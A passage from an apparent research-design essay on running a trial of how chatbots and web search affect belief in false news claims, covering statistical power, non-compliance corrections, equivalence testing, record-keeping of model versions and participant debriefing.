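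The table assumes that *s* is 10 percentage points. This figure is also invented, but the published p-values imply a spread of very roughly 7 points in study 1 and 14 points in study 5.

| False claims | Judgements needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 24 | 11,500 | 5,770 |
| 30 | 3,870 | 1,930 |
| 40 | 2,320 | 1,160 |
| 60 | 1,660 | 830 |
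| 120 | 1,290 | 650 |

With 30 claims and 1,930 people per group, doubling the number of people would raise power from 80% to only 85%. Doubling the number of claims and spreading the same people over them would raise it to 94%. With 13 false claims, as in study 1, power could not exceed 58% under these assumptions, however many people took part.

Judd and colleagues find that many researchers are surprised that a study can have many participants and still lack power. They cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items to judge. Choosing very similar claims would raise power, but the results would then apply only to claims of that kind.

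Testing five groups requires more participants. If the team plans four comparisons between groups and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, each comparison has to meet a stricter threshold of p < 0.0125. With 120 false claims, that takes about 1,010 people per group, or about 5,060 in all. Each person would judge two true claims and two false ones, with one fresh and one old claim in each pair. Elsweiler and colleagues' participants took about seven minutes on average to check one article and finish the survey, so a session might last half an hour.

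A trial of this size can detect only large differences between kinds of claim. Comparing the search effect on claims with and without reliable coverage puts half the claims on each side, so the standard error is twice that of the overall search effect. The trial could reliably detect a gap of about 12 points, such as a 9-point rise without coverage and a 3-point fall with it.

### Correcting for people who ignore the request

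Some people will ignore the request to use a tool, so the difference between the groups will understate the effect of using it. The extension records who used a tool, so the team can correct for this.

In study 1, asking people to search raised belief in false articles by 5.7 points. Nobody recorded how many searched, so suppose that 20% of the comparison group did so unprompted and 70% of the group that was asked (both invented). The request then raised searching by 50 percentage points. The other half of the people would have behaved the same way whether asked or not, so the whole 5.7 points must come from the half who searched because of the request:

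5.7 ÷ 0.50 = 11.4 points

If the request had raised searching by 80 points, the answer would be 7.1. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The groups were alike before the request and remained so despite people dropping out.
- The request affected belief only by getting people to search. This is doubtful if the instructions also made people read more carefully.
- Nobody searched only because they had not been asked.
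- One person's assignment did not affect what anybody else believed.

Even if all of these hold, the 11.4 points apply only to people who search because they were asked, not to people who always search or never do. Dividing by 0.50 also doubles the uncertainty. The 95% interval for study 1 runs from about 0.3 to 11 points, so the corrected interval runs from about 0.7 to 22.

The corrected figure is close to the 10.7 points in study 5. But the 50 points are a guess, so this is weak evidence that low compliance explains the difference between the two studies.

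A trial loses statistical power when people ignore the request to use the tool, and no correction can recover it. If a tool raises belief by 6 points among those who use it but the request gets only half of people to use it, the measured effect is 3 points. Detecting that takes about 3,760 independent judgements per group instead of 960. The team should make the tool easy to open and give people enough time to use it. Refusing to pay those who don't use it could bring back the drop-out problem.

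### Showing that two tools are equally good

The trial may find no significant difference between the chatbot and ordinary search, either because there is no meaningful difference or because the study was too small or its data too variable to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). The UK researchers who called chatbots as effective as search could not distinguish between these explanations, because their interval was wider than the range they had called negligible. They also did no formal power analysis and based the size of their trial on similar studies.

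The remedy is an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends deciding beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter and then running two one-sided tests. If that difference is 5 points, the tools count as equivalent within 5 points when one test rules out that the chatbot is at least 5 points worse than search and the other rules out that it is at least 5 points better, both at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5.

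An interval from −2 to 4 would show equivalence, while one from −1 to 9 would be inconclusive. An interval from 1 to 4 would show that the tools differ, but by too little to matter.

Choosing the margin is the hard part. The search effect in study 1 was 5.7 points, so two tools could count as equivalent within 5 points even if one caused most of that harm and the other caused none. A margin of 3 points would be more convincing, but with 120 false claims and the same invented spread between claims, it would require about 10,600 people per group, compared with 1,110 for a margin of 5 points. The planned trial could therefore just about support a claim of equivalence within 5 points, and the team should state that margin whenever it makes the claim.

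### Keeping records and repeating the test

The extension should save every query, the full results page, the pages people open, and each AI answer with its links. Saving the results alone is not enough because the pages people open can differ in quality from the results they see. In Elsweiler and colleagues' study, people who got no search tip saw results with an average source-quality score of 90.4 but opened pages that averaged 86.2.

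The records also need the date, the user's country and language, and the product's model version and settings. Companies change their products without much notice, and Full Fact's dispute with OpenAI shows how easily people can later disagree about which version a test used. The version for developers stays the same for longer, but people check claims with the consumer app, so the trial should use the app and record what it displays.

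A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If it gets a claim wrong in 20% of attempts, a single attempt will miss the fault 80% of the time, while ten attempts will miss it 11% of the time. Elsweiler and colleagues ran each of their simulated search strategies ten times for this reason. The trial's team should also run each claim ten times through both the chatbot and the redesigned tool, on the day people judge it. The repeated answers show whether participants saw a typical answer.

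Comparing people who got good answers with people who got bad ones would have the same weakness as splitting study 5's searchers by the quality of their results. To learn how a wrong answer affects belief, the team could run a smaller experiment that shows people randomly chosen saved answers, much as Pogacar and colleagues did with search results.

The whole trial is too expensive to repeat with every update. It is cheaper to test the tool's answers every few months on two sets of claims, one new and one fixed. The new set shows how the tool handles fresh stories. The fixed set shows whether the tool has changed, though it gets easier with time, as study 5's false articles did. If the company still offers the old model version, running it on the new claims would help to tell whether the model has improved or the new claims are easier. If failures rise or fall by more than an amount chosen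 in advance, the team should run the trial with people again.

### What testing the answers alone can't show

Tests of AI answers, such as NPR's, don't measure what readers believe. A tool could improve from 80% to 90% correct answers without changing what people believe if the extra correct answers concern stories that hardly anyone believed.

The testers also write the questions, whereas people in a trial write their own, and some will paste in a headline or ask why an event happened when it did not. Later tests can take real questions from the trial's records, in the proportions that people ask them. This would also answer Google's objection that NPR's queries were unrepresentative.

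### Telling people which claims were false

A trial like this may leave some participants believing false claims, possibly because of the tool being tested. In the United States, research ethics boards require researchers to debrief participants by telling them what was false and why the study showed it to them. But *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024) warns that there is little evidence on whether debriefing undoes the harm.

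Some of the evidence is encouraging. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, contacted 1,547 people a week after they had seen fake stories about COVID-19 and received a detailed debriefing. False beliefs and false memories about the stories had declined, and people were also less likely to believe fake stories they had not seen before.

That last finding complicates the three-week follow-up, since a debriefing that works as a short lesson for everyone may hide differences between the groups. Jaidka and colleagues say they held back the full debriefing until after the second session to measure what people remembered instead of the effect of a second correction. However, another passage in their paper describes a debriefing after each session. Delaying the full debriefing leaves the comparison group uncorrected for a week. Churina and colleagues debriefed people after each session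 but did not say which claims were false.

Immediate debriefing, as in the last two *Nature* experiments, is the better choice because it doesn't leave people uncorrected for three weeks. However, the follow-up will then measure only what each tool adds to a good debriefing. That difference may be smaller, but the comparison remains fair because every group gets the same debriefing.

The debriefing should list the true claims as well as the false ones, so that people don't leave doubting accurate news. For participants who used AI, it should also correct any false statements in the answers they received, which requires someone to check the saved answers. A general correction could go out immediately and a personal one a few days later.

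People who drop out partway through need the debriefing too. In study 1, more than half of those who got past the consent questions never finished. The team should ask participants for contact details before showing them any claims, and send the corrections to everyone who saw at least one claim.
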